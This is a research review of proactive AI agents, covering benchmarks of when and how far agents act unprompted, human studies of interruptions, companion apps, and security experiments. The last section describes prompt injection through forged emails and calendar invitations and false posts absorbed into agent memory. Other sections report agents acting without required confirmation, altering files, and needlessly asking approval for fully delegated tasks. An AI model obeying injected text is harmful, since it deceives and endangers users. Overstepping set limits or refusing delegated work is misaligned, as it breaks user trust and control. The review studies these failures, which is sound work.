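The timing scores probably understate the agents' judgment. Across all combinations, agents attended to the urgent task immediately in 44 percent of runs but explicitly postponed the other one in only 11 percent. An agent that reviewed Jordan's purchase and said nothing about the warranty scored zero, even though it had chosen the right task. Jordan would still have had reason to complain, because a task the agent drops without comment may never come up again. Each combination's score is also based on only ten distinct situations, however many times the researchers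 repeated them.

Moving Claude Opus 5 from the Claude Code harness to OpenClaw raised its timing score by 21 points and lowered its depth agreement by almost 4. A model's result in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

More capable agents were only slightly better at judging when to act and how far to go. Across individual runs, task capability had a correlation of 0.31 with timing and 0.34 with depth agreement, so it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in either. Among the 23 combinations, capability ranged from 14 to 67, while depth agreement stayed between 36 and 54 percent. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex gained 9 points in capability but less than 3 in depth agreement.

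Agents also got the depth wrong by doing too little. When the user had fully delegated a task, agents made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77 percent of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46 percent. Agents suited users who liked to review everything better than users who wanted the work done. Asking for approval is safer than acting without permission, but it does little for a user who has already said "just order it."

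### Simulated users and model judges

The two models that rated trust, Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored Claude Opus 5 at 4.60 out of 5 for perceived competence and 4.72 for understandability, although it had misjudged the user's preferred depth in nearly half its tasks. Their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth agreement. The judges had the user's stated preferences and the whole visible history, so they could have marked the agent down for overstepping, but they mostly rewarded good work. In Oh and colleagues' study of 30 people, trust fell sharply after a single such misstep.

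A developer who used these judges to improve an agent could therefore raise its trust score by making it more competent, even if it became no more respectful of limits.

The two judges gave the same verdict on timing in 90 percent of runs, but they would have agreed about 82 percent of the time by chance, because both nearly always failed the agent. They differed more on whether the agent had picked the right task for immediate attention. Gemini's verdict was yes in 57 percent of runs and Qwen's in 31 percent. They ranked the 23 combinations in almost the same order for capability, so model judges are more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether any one of them is good enough.

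Simulated users have a different weakness, which is that their reactions reflect the researchers' assumptions about users. In Proactivity-Gym, fixed rules decide whether the user approves, declines or postpones a request, and a language model only words the reply. This makes the test fair and repeatable, because the agent can't talk the user into granting a permission that the scenario withholds. But if the rules make the simulated user Jordan welcome a stock check on Tuesday morning, a high score shows only that the agent fits the rules, and a real shopper might not be pleased.

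PARE-Bench leaves more of the decision to the model that plays the user. Nathani and colleagues tried different models in that role and found that the assistants' ranking stayed the same. They acknowledge that none of these simulated users gets tired, has moods or juggles several things at once as a person does, and that all of them are about equally trusting. Interruptions don't disrupt a simulated user's day, so no simulation can measure how much they disrupt a real user's, or predict when a real user will get fed up and turn the agent off.

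### Preparing ahead and remembering to act

*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called ProAct, which can prepare help early and present it later. After each exchange, ProAct predicts what the user may need next, researches the most promising predictions, and decides whether to present the results, save them for a later answer or store them silently.

The benchmark has 200 scenarios, each with a fictional set of facts and a chain of questions that a simulated user wants answered. In one, a young analyst who has just received a first paycheck asks how much the employer adds to retirement savings. The next question is fairly predictable: how to enroll. If the agent has already explained enrollment, the simulated user skips that question.

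| | Waits for questions | Idle-time search without predictions | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to cover everything essential | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Unsupported claims | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens per scenario | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Searching in idle time without predicting what the user would want used 69,800 tokens and achieved almost nothing. ProAct used 111,800 tokens and saved 1.2 turns, or about 93,000 tokens per turn saved, which is close to OpenClaw's estimate for one heartbeat with the full conversation history. When Hu and colleagues raised the search budget in steps from 4 to 16 on a subset of 50 scenarios, the share of predictable needs that ProAct anticipated rose from 25 to 43 percent, but the number of turns leveled off or fluctuated.

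Much of the saving in turns may come simply from volunteering more in each answer. A decision procedure adapted from Lu and colleagues' 2024 paper anticipated only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs, compared with ProAct's 703, yet it covered everything essential in 7.15 turns, only a quarter of a turn more than ProAct. The scoring also favors agents that say more, because the user saves a turn whenever the agent covers a later question, and none of the measures counts the time users spend reading material they didn't want.

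Other preparation involves remembering something the user has already said and acting on it at the right moment, which psychologists call prospective memory. Bei and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to share some slides once they are approved. A later message about revisions may seem relevant, but the agent should not share the slides then. When the approval arrives, it should share them without another request, and only once.

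Most memory systems for agents retrieve whatever looks relevant, and on a test of delayed intentions this made some agents more intrusive. With no added memory, Claude Haiku acted on 48 percent of the intentions it should have acted on, with a false-alarm rate of 58 percent. Adding a retrieval system called MemoryOS raised the share of intentions acted on to 60 percent, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 84 percent. Bei and colleagues' own system, which stores each intention with its condition and separately judges whether new evidence meets that condition, acted on 64 percent with a false-alarm rate of 8 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a rival memory system had slightly fewer false alarms than theirs but also caught fewer intentions, so the advantage over the best alternative is smaller than the comparison with MemoryOS suggests.

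A user may have told an agent weeks ago that he was still negotiating with a supplier. Retrieving that remark is easier than working out whether today's email means the negotiations have ended.

### Timing in a group chat

The PITCH benchmark in *When Should AI Chime In?* tests only timing. The agent receives a finished message that would help a group at some point in its conversation, such as information about hotel prices, and has to decide when to post it. Posting the prices before anyone has mentioned accommodation distracts the group, and it is too late to post them once the group has chosen a hotel.

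In one study, 89 participants in groups of two to four discussed a research question or planned a trip or event by text. Afterward they wrote messages that could have helped and marked the ideal turn and the range of acceptable turns for each one. They made 1,091 judgments about 384 messages. The participants agreed on a single ideal turn for only 30 percent of the messages, but they shared at least one acceptable turn for 77 percent. The researchers therefore counted a placement as ideal if it matched any participant's choice.

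The evaluation covered 15 models in 28 configurations. The models first received the whole transcript, then received it live, one turn at a time, with no way to retract a message after sending it.

| | Matched someone's ideal turn | Fell in someone's acceptable range | Came before every acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | Almost never |
| Models deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
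| People deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| A random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | Not reported |

In live runs, the models posted too early in nearly half the cases and too late in only 1 percent. This is partly because a small chance of error at each turn adds up over many turns. Suppose the right moment is turn 26 of 52, and at each earlier turn the agent has a 3 percent chance of wrongly deciding to post. The chance that it posts before turn 26 is then 53 percent. An agent that watches a mailbox all day makes far more such decisions, so at the same error rate it would be more likely to act too early.

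The models' reasoning also partly explains their poor timing. Another model classified their recorded reasons for posting, and in 93 percent of cases the only argument was that the message fit the current point in the conversation. Only 0.14 percent of cases included reasoning about whether to wait. The models could wait by answering "no" at any turn, but they based their answers on relevance. Showing them the next five turns raised the share of ideal placements only to 22.4 percent.

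The human comparison is less reliable than the other results. The people deciding live had no connection to the conversations. They were recruited online and paid a bonus for good placements. The paper gives two different counts of their placements, 192 and 331. With either count, the margin of error is about as large as their 4.7-point lead over the average model. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, easily beat them, matching an ideal turn 32.8 percent of the time. People also found the task hard, so some of the models' difficulty comes from having to decide without knowing what happens next.

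The participants in these conversations received none of the messages while they were talking. They chose the ideal turns for them afterward, with the full transcript in view, and a message posted at one of those turns might have changed the rest of the discussion.

### Human verdicts on newer models

Pei and colleagues used human judges on a larger scale and with more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each of their 400 scenarios is a short sequence of four to six events in someone's email, calendar, chat or other apps, with further evidence in files and a database. The researchers stopped each sequence at various points, and the agent could then look things up before taking one action or none. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 responses, recording whether each was acceptable and, if not, whether it came too early or too late and did too little or too much.

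| Model | Took no action | Too early | Too much | Wrongly did nothing | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 0.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 0.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 51.8% |

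Of the 3,575 responses that the annotators rejected, 61 percent came too early, did too much, or both. The two best models also intervened least often. At the moments where the researchers could compare both Gemini models, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened much more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 5.9 percentage points from extra interventions that the annotators accepted, but lost 20.7 by intervening when Flash had rightly done nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely failed to intervene when it should have, but only because it intervened almost every time.

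Agents that looked things up tended to give better help. When agents only alerted the user, the annotators accepted 59 percent of the alerts from agents that had read a relevant file or record and 41 percent of the others. The gap shrank to about 9 percentage points when Pei and colleagues adjusted for the model and the situation.

More information could also lead an agent to say too much. In one family scenario, a stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning. The annotator judged this message excessive, although the extra details would have made an ordinary message more helpful.

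These results may be compatible with those from Proactivity-Gym, where agents often failed to carry out tasks that the user had handed over, although the two seem to conflict. In Pei and colleagues' test, 69 percent of the responses were alerts and only 16 percent carried something out. An agent that readily alerts its user but hesitates to act would do badly on both tests, because it would interrupt too soon in Pei and colleagues' test and ask for needless approval in Proactivity-Gym.

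Only one annotator judged each response, and the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, so another group might have judged differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, wrote the scenarios, and human reviewers sent 111 of the 400 back for revision before use. Every scenario contains a real need within a handful of events. An ordinary mailbox may go hundreds of events without one, so an agent equally prone to speaking too early would produce many more false alarms there for each useful intervention.

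## Experiments and field studies with people

Studies of how people react to unrequested help have mostly involved programmers, whose tools already record what they type, accept and dismiss.

### What an interruption costs

The time lost to an interruption includes the time it takes to get back into the interrupted task. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite measurements by Meyer and colleagues (2024), who found that on-screen interruptions made it harder for programmers to understand code. Programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover when they were fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when they were working on architecture or security.

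People lose this time even when they welcome the help. Suppose a suggestion interrupts a developer whether or not she wants it, but saves her 20 minutes only if she does. If she needs 15 minutes to recover from the interruption, Horvitz's threshold requires a 75 percent chance that she wants the suggestion. If she needs only two minutes, the threshold falls to 10 percent, so whether the same suggestion is worth making can depend on when the agent makes it.

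People probably recover fastest from interruptions that come between tasks. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite 2005 research by Iqbal, Bailey and others, which found that mental workload drops at the boundaries between parts of a task. When a programmer commits code, saving a finished piece of work to the project's history, she no longer has to keep its details in her head and has attention to spare for something new.

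Waiting for the user to ask also has a drawback. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues (2018) followed 17 developers through 4,910 tasks and found that self-interruptions could be more disruptive than interruptions from outside. A developer who stops coding to explain her problem to a chatbot is interrupting herself. The study did not cover chatbots, but it suggests that a well-timed offer of help might disrupt her less than stopping to ask for it.

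### Programming help in controlled experiments

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recruited 65 students for an online experiment with an assistant that could read their code. The assistant offered suggestions in a chat window after a student had been idle for five seconds, at most once every 20 seconds. If a student ran code that produced an error, the assistant offered help immediately. Each suggestion appeared as a one-sentence summary that the student could expand.

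The assistant came in three versions. A basic version only made suggestions, and another added a button for previewing a change in the code itself. A persistent version had no preview button, waited five seconds instead of 20, showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the model's instructions. Each student spent 20 minutes with one of these versions and 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot, in random order.

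| Version | Shortest wait between suggestions | Suggestions at a time | Increase in tests passed, compared with the chatbot | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 seconds | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version improved students' work about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of its users preferred it to the chatbot. They called it "distracting" and "annoying". A company that measured only output would not have noticed this dissatisfaction until people began switching the assistant off. Students opened more suggestions per task in the persistent version than in the basic one (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although neither difference was statistically significant.

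Bui and Evangelopoulos oversimplify when they present the preference figures as a comparison between a "state-aware" assistant and a persistent one. As far as Chen and colleagues describe it, the persistent version also watched for idle moments, but it waited less, showed more and had poorer instructions. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three differences. Each percentage also comes from only about 20 people, because the students were divided among three versions.

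The experiment does not show how much of the gain in tests passed came from the assistant speaking first, because the ordinary chatbot could not see the students' code. One student found the chatbot "pretty useless" for that reason. An assistant that could read the code but waited for questions might have helped just as much.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu and colleagues compared three versions of a programming assistant called Codellaborator. Eighteen computer science students each used all three in sessions of about 90 minutes, so differences between groups of people can't explain the results. Proactive help made the students more efficient than help they had to request, but it also disrupted their work. Visible signs of the assistant's presence eased the disruption, perhaps because students who could see a message coming could finish a line first. However, all 18 students came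 from one university and worked on tasks the researchers had set.

### Suggestions during ordinary work

Programmers doing their own work also seem to prefer fewer, later suggestions. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), by Al Awad and colleagues, describes a deployment in three phases. Developers accepted 4.9 percent of suggestions that appeared without delay (267 of 5,460), 15.4 percent with a fixed delay (189 of 1,225), and 18.6 percent with a delay that adapted to each developer's behavior (192 of 1,032).

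The phases ran one after another, so something else could have changed between them, but it would have to be a large change to triple the acceptance rate. The further gain from adapting the delay is less certain, because the margins of error for the last two phases overlap. It is also unclear whether developers ended up with more useful code. A delay withholds many suggestions, including some that a developer would have accepted, and the acceptance rate can rise just because fewer suggestions are shown. The raw counts can't resolve this, because the phases differed in length. Bui and Evangelopoulos report that the delays cut wasted calls to the model by 75 percent, which saved the operator money.

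*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found a similar pattern without changing the timing of suggestions. Accepted suggestions tended to come after longer gaps than rejected ones. The paper proposes that frequent suggestions may break developers' concentration. But accepted suggestions also came from developers who had accepted more in the past, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between developers.

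Kuo and colleagues tested a more talkative assistant in May and June 2025. They added it to Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, which employs two of the researchers and supported the research. Professional developers used it for at least five days on their own projects, in 12 programming languages. The assistant offered advice on code quality when developers gave the editor's AI an ambiguous instruction, declined an edit the AI had proposed, or committed code. They could open, dismiss or ignore the advice.

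Developers opened 52 percent of the 155 offers that followed a commit, 46 percent of the 35 that followed an ambiguous instruction, and 31 percent of the 39 that followed a declined edit. They dismissed 62 percent of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one developer said these felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues conclude that the best time to make offers is at the boundaries between tasks.

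The figures support part of that conclusion. The six-point difference between commits and ambiguous instructions is too small to mean much with only 35 offers in one group. The larger gap between commits and declined edits could come from what the assistant offered as well as when. After a commit, it offered to review finished work, while after a declined edit, it offered more of what the developer had just turned down. To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment would have to make the same offer at different moments.

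The assistant recorded activity on 18 machines on the first day and only 8 on the fifth. People opened its offers at a steady rate, which Kuo and colleagues read as a sign that the advice did not lose its value with repetition. It could equally mean that the people who disliked the advice had left. Among the 15 who completed the surveys, 66 percent said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27 percent rated its suggestions as reliable. To protect privacy, the researchers collected no code, so they could not check whether the code improved.

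Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion that the assistant offered unprompted, compared with 101 seconds for one they had requested. Some of this gap may come from the type of suggestion rather than from the assistant acting first. The unprompted suggestions were mostly patches that developers could apply with a click, while 42 percent of the requested ones were examples that they had to adapt themselves.

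In an earlier round of sessions, seven JetBrains developers often rejected a suggestion because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved of it. This makes dismissals hard to interpret. An agent that treated every dismissal as a lack of interest would stop offering advice that people wanted an hour later. The pilot group also found it intrusive when the chat window opened by itself, so the final version showed a small notice near the cursor and let the developer decide what to do next.

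### Overnight help and overstepping

An agent can avoid interrupting its user by working while they sleep. Oh and colleagues, who built the Proactivity-Gym simulations, asked 30 people whether they would want this even if the work contained mistakes. The participants, 24 students and six professionals, were all familiar with language models. They read 14 scenarios and answered as if they were the user.

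In three of the scenarios, immediate help would use up something the user needed. In one, the user has to finish a job application tonight, which will take eight of the ten points left in their daily AI allowance. The agent can spend six points now writing up the user's work history for a different application, or do this overnight, after the allowance renews. Participants accepted this kind of immediate help 26.7 percent of the time, although the work was correct. They accepted overnight help 97.8 percent of the time, although it needed correction in the morning, and were willing to spend an average of 20 minutes fixing it.

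This large difference is weak evidence about interruptions, because the immediate help also damaged the user's current work. Oh and colleagues included a fairer comparison, in which immediate help took ten minutes to review and didn't threaten a deadline or any resource. Even then, participants preferred overnight help 64.4 percent of the time. One participant who disagreed pointed out that nobody can correct an agent midway if it goes wrong overnight.

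Participants also followed four agents through a simulated week. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking and reports it afterward. The session is in a free slot, and all its details are correct.

At three points in the week, participants rated their trust in the agent from one to five. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent first went as far as the user wanted and then went too far or not far enough. It rose by 1.27 points when an agent corrected such behavior. When an agent lapsed once and then returned to good behavior, trust ended at 3.43, a full point below where it had started, even though participants rated the final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. The agents' work was correct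 throughout, so a lack of competence can't explain the loss.

People forgave unnecessary questions more readily than unauthorized actions. In another set of scenarios, participants chose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's wishes about approval and one that respected those wishes but left something out. When the user wanted to approve each action, 68.3 percent of choices went to the agent that asked, despite its incomplete work. When the user had delegated the task entirely, only 15 percent went to the agent that acted without asking but left something out, and the rest went to the one that asked first but did complete work. The agents in Proactivity-Gym erred mostly by asking too much, which people apparently mind less than unauthorized action. Still, one participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

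Participants only read about these agents, so they had nothing at stake. They covered a week in a few minutes, and in the language class log the user repeats the instruction on the third day, just before the agent breaks it. The questionnaire also reminded participants of their previous rating. Someone with a real calendar might never notice an extra 15-minute entry, or might be much angrier if it led a colleague to book a meeting elsewhere. The direction of the results is plausible, but the size of the drop in trust, 1.86 points, may differ for real users.

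### Glasses, headsets and meetings

Away from a desk, an agent has to infer what someone needs from what it can see and hear. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) connected smart glasses to a language model that offers help such as bus arrival times near a stop and price comparisons in a shop. Twenty people wore the prototype to record their daily lives, and later rated the help that ProAgent and several rival systems generated from those recordings. Eighty-five percent were satisfied with ProAgent and willing to use it. Seventy-five percent found it unintrusive, and the rest were neutral.

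Participants in that evaluation didn't have to stop walking or break off a conversation to deal with a message, so the intrusiveness rating is closer to a prediction of how intrusive the messages would be. Their complaints about the rival systems are more useful. Some systems reacted to subway advertisements while the wearer was looking at a phone. Others asked whether the wearer needed help instead of giving an arrival time or a discount. A question with no content interrupts people without giving them anything, even though asking first is normally the cautious choice.

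ProAgent's participants had also marked the periods in their recordings when help would have been acceptable. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average. Participants sometimes accepted reminders they had not marked as needed, such as one to get up after sitting for a long time, so the marks were an imperfect guide to what they wanted. People may overlook their own needs, or they may judge a suggestion more generously once they see it.

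Google researchers compared a proactive assistant for augmented reality headsets with one that waits for spoken commands (Du and Lee, 2025, *Sensible Agent*). Ten people tried both in 12 staged or filmed situations, such as reading a menu and cooking. The proactive assistant suggested something suited to the situation, and the wearer could answer with a nod, a glance or a thumbs-up. Participants rated its mental demand at 21.1 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.0 for the voice assistant. Each exchange with the proactive assistant took longer, 28.5 seconds against 16.4, because the wearer had to confirm the suggestion before receiving an answer, but participants still preferred it.

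The two assistants differed in more than initiative. Wearers of the voice assistant had to phrase a question and say it aloud, which is awkward on a bus, so some of the relief may have come from being able to nod instead. The situations also made the need fairly obvious, since a person holding a menu probably wants to choose a dish. Someone walking past a restaurant may not want that help.

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a speech agent that reads a document before a Zoom call, listens to the discussion, and corrects a factual error if the group does not catch it within a few turns. The team tested it with 23 people in 14 sessions. In each session, a researcher led a discussion of a scientific paper and deliberately misstated some facts. Of the agent's 164 decisions to step in, 85 percent came within two turns of the problem, and 148 of its statements fully matched the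 paper under discussion.

At first, Jarvis waited for a pause and then spoke. In the next part of each session, it raised a virtual hand and spoke only after the researcher gave permission. The average rating for being unintrusive rose from 3.57 to 4.70 out of 5. Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred having it speak directly, and eight said it depended.

Every group experienced the conditions in the same order, so the raised-hand condition always came after people had grown used to the agent. The researchers acknowledge this and do not treat the ratings as a controlled comparison. The preference votes have the same weakness, and with eight people undecided, they don't justify a single rule for all meetings. Raising a hand also delayed the agent's contributions. The median wait was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits exceeded 50 seconds, and nine contributions expired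 before anyone called on the agent.

Later parts of the session made Jarvis quicker or slower to step in, and participants showed no clear preference. They cared more about evidence. When the agent displayed the page it was citing, the average rating for trust in its answers rose from 2.48 to 4.74, and the number of participants who said they had looked at the source rose from 8 to 18. Order affects these figures too, but 21 of the 23 also said they preferred having the source on screen. The office manager might likewise find a warning about the renewal date easier to judge if the supplier's email and the budget line appeared beside it.

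### Companions that write first

An assistant's message is supposed to be useful, so its user can dismiss a bad one as a mistake, but an AI companion, which people treat as a friend or partner, may send a message just to keep in touch. *A Life of Its Own*, by Feng, Xiao and Shen, examines how people configure and experience companions that a heartbeat can wake. The researchers read the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects, comparing four companion systems with four assistants that use largely the same mechanisms. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described the agent as a romantic partner.

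The assistants generally needed a practical reason to make contact. GAIA, for example, acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tasks it is already tracking. The companion app Miru, however, may greet a user just because she has been quiet for a long time or has not answered its last message. Turning down a reminder has no social consequences for the user, but the researchers point out that declining a "thinking of you" message can feel like a rebuff.

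The projects also differ in what can stop a message. Miru's program code checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers anything. The assistant Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours. GAIA only instructs the model to stop without notifying the user if a background run started by mistake, and no code enforces this. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, the model has to write an explicit marker to stay silent. If it omits the marker, the software pushes whatever it wrote to the user's phone. All four might behave identically for weeks, and the user could not tell from the conversation which limits are enforced by code.

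Systems respond to a user's refusal in different ways. When a user declines a game in the companion N.E.K.O, the software waits longer before the next invitation. The assistant Leon makes similar suggestions less often if a model decides that the user's reply was a refusal. The model could count a reply such as "maybe later" as a refusal or not. Miru adds the user's responses to its earlier messages to its record of the relationship, where they may influence its later behavior. The researchers found no code that shows this record to the user.

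The interviewees knew that they had set the timers, but they still felt that the agent had made a choice. One had mentioned in passing a school that she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website, and she was deeply moved. "Waking him up was programmed," she said, but what he did next "was something he decided at that moment." Her distinction resembles the one between mode of invocation and initiative, since she had chosen when the agent would wake and the model had selected the task.

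This feeling influenced what people allowed their agents to do. One woman deleted much of her companion's instructions after it complained that they were too controlling. Another worked hard to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Most of the firmer limits concerned money or came after something had gone wrong. One participant required her agent to get confirmation before ordering food. Another gave her agent read-only access to files, but only after it had altered some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. A third made her agent delete and revise a forum post that disclosed her occupation.

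The researchers warn that people may attribute a decision to the companion when a developer's default or a user's setting made it possible. They recommend that software store a refusal as an enforced rule and send nothing unless the model actively decides to. They also argue that users should always be able to inspect and correct what an agent records about them and what it does in the outside world, such as posting in public or buying something. They do not ask for complete visibility, because several participants chose not to read their companions' diaries or letters.

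The code supports these recommendations more directly than the interviews do. The researchers did not run any of the 12 systems, so they can say what a program permits but not how often it sends an unwanted message. The ten participants came from one social media platform and had all chosen to build or modify a companion, and nobody verified their accounts of how it worked. People who downloaded a finished product and received unprompted messages from it might react very differently.

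### Long use, other people and completed actions

Across these studies, despite their different designs, people responded better to help that arrived at a pause in their work, and they wanted agents to keep to the limits they had set. A good default is harder to set because people disagree about where the limits belong. In Kuo and colleagues' field study, one developer wanted the assistant to review every commit automatically, while another was annoyed at having to dismiss the offer. ProAgent's price comparisons irritated a participant who wanted them only for expensive purchases.

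Almost all of the evidence comes from short use. Chen and colleagues' students used a proactive assistant for 20 minutes, and the field study required five active days, by which time most of its machines had become inactive. Bui and Evangelopoulos mention a 23-day deployment by Brady (2026) of an agent that worked through email and the web, but they cite it as an example of a working system, not as a measurement of its effect on people. The companion interviews cover relationships of up to two years but rely on participants' memories. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether an office manager would still read an agent's warnings after six months or would approve them without looking.

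The researchers also asked mainly about the person the agent serves. Jarvis is a partial exception, since everyone in the meeting could rate whether it interrupted others. Nobody interviewed the pen pals who received a companion's letters, or asked whether they knew who had written them. In the renewal example, a satisfaction survey of the office manager would not show whether the budget holder was grateful for an early warning or wasted a morning rearranging payments because of a date that the supplier later corrected.

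The largest gap is in research on agents that carry out consequential actions instead of suggesting them. The developers in the field study decided whether to apply each patch, and the headset wearers confirmed each suggestion. Participants in Oh and colleagues' experiment judged agents that acted without permission, but only in hypothetical scenarios. The altered files and the forum post in the companion interviews were real, but in both cases the user found out and could respond, and interviews can't reveal actions that users never discovered.

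## Security experiments and reported incidents

An agent that processes a user's email reads text from strangers. They may include text that the agent treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. This works because the model receives the user's instructions and the stranger's email in the same prompt and can confuse the two. A chatbot connected to a mailbox has this weakness too, but when incoming email triggers the agent, the stranger can also decide when it runs.

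### Who can start a run

Suppose someone forges a renewal notice from the office manager's software supplier. If the manager uses a chatbot, the forgery has no effect until he asks about his mail, and then he sees the answer on his screen. If every supplier email starts an agent run, the forger can choose when that happens, such as three on a Sunday morning, and the forged email is the first new thing the agent reads. The manager doesn't know that the agent ran, so he has no reason to check what it did.

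The forger can also keep trying. If one email has a 1 percent chance of fooling the agent, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, because an agent that resists one wording will probably resist similar ones. A spam filter might also block most of the emails. With a chatbot, however, no attempt could succeed until the user asked about his mail, and he might notice 100 strange notices from one supplier.

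Other triggers give an outsider less control. With a heartbeat, a planted email waits up to half an hour for the next check. With a fixed nightly schedule, the outsider can't start a run, although the agent will still read whatever has arrived by then. Security therefore depends more on who can start a run and whose text the agent reads during it than on whether a person typed a prompt.

In an older pattern of attack, planted instructions take effect only after the victim prompts the assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistant, using calendar invitations that contained instructions. When the victim later asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation and could follow the instructions, for example by operating devices in the victim's home. The researchers rated 73 percent of the threats they analyzed as high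 or critical and reported them to Google, which introduced defenses against them. The researchers judged that the remaining risk with these defenses would be very low to medium, so the attacks are a poor guide to what works against Gemini now. If the agent had run whenever an invitation arrived, the attacker would not have had to wait for the victim's question.

### False information absorbed during a heartbeat

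An outsider may be able to mislead an agent with an ordinary false statement, without planting an instruction. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would pick up such a statement during a heartbeat and later repeat it to its user. By default, OpenClaw's heartbeats share a session with the user's conversation, so what the agent reads in the background stays in its context when it answers the user. If the agent then saves notes, the statement can enter its long-term memory and outlast the session.

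For example, an email might wrongly state that the supplier now requires 90 days' notice to cancel. The office manager never opens the email, but the agent reads it and saves the figure in its notes. When he asks weeks later how long he has to cancel, the agent answers from those notes without indicating that the figure came from a stranger.

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments on a private copy of Moltbook, a social network whose members are mostly AI agents, so that no one else's agent would see the false posts. They set up five OpenClaw agents, all using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, with different personalities written into their instructions. Of the nine false posts they wrote, three recommended versions of real software packages with known security flaws, three promoted the riskier of two invented financial services, and three cited research papers that do not exist. An agent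 read one of these posts during a heartbeat and later received a user's request on the same subject. Another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the agent had acted on the false information without mentioning the problem, and the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

In the first study, the user's request came immediately afterward, in the same session. When a community moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed with it, the post misled the agents in an average of 47 percent of runs. The agent with a bold personality was misled 61 percent of the time and the skeptical one 17 percent. Agreement in the comments had more influence than the author's status. This favors attackers, who can create several accounts more easily than become a moderator.

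Access to web search lowered the average only to 44 percent. Searching was optional, and some agents that searched still trusted the post. On the financial questions, the bold agent did worse with search (92 percent) than without it (67 percent), although each figure comes from only 12 runs.

The second study tested whether the false claim would carry over into a new session. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated tasks. The user then either asked it to save its notes in one of several ways or did not ask. In a new session, the agent received a request that did not mention the post. The third study repeated this under more realistic conditions, with one false post among 20 and OpenClaw trimming older material from the context as usual. The table gives the results for runs without web search.

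| What the user asked the agent to save | Saved the false claim: single post | Misled later: single post | Saved the false claim: 1 post in 20 | Misled later: 1 post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting, as a casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
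| Useful findings, after reviewing the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The right-hand columns are closer to ordinary use than the most striking result, 75.6 percent. Web search reduced the highest figure in the last column from 17.8 to 11.1 percent. Each percentage is based on 45 runs (five agents and nine posts), so the fourth-row drop from 17.8 to 13.3 percent saved is a difference of two runs and probably means nothing.

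No false claim reached long-term memory in either study unless the user asked the agent to save something. None of these requests mentioned the post, so the user contributed to the lasting damage unknowingly. OpenClaw also has an optional step in which a model chooses what to keep before the harness shortens a long session. If a session is long enough to reach that step, a false claim might be saved without a user request, but the experiments do not establish how often this would happen.

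All three studies exposed the agents through heartbeats. None had a user ask an agent to read the same post, so the results can't show that agents are more gullible in the background. Zhang and colleagues argue that the user is worse off for a different reason. When a user requests a search, the answer will probably come with a source the user can check, whereas a remembered claim looks like the agent's own knowledge. This is plausible, but they did not test it with people.

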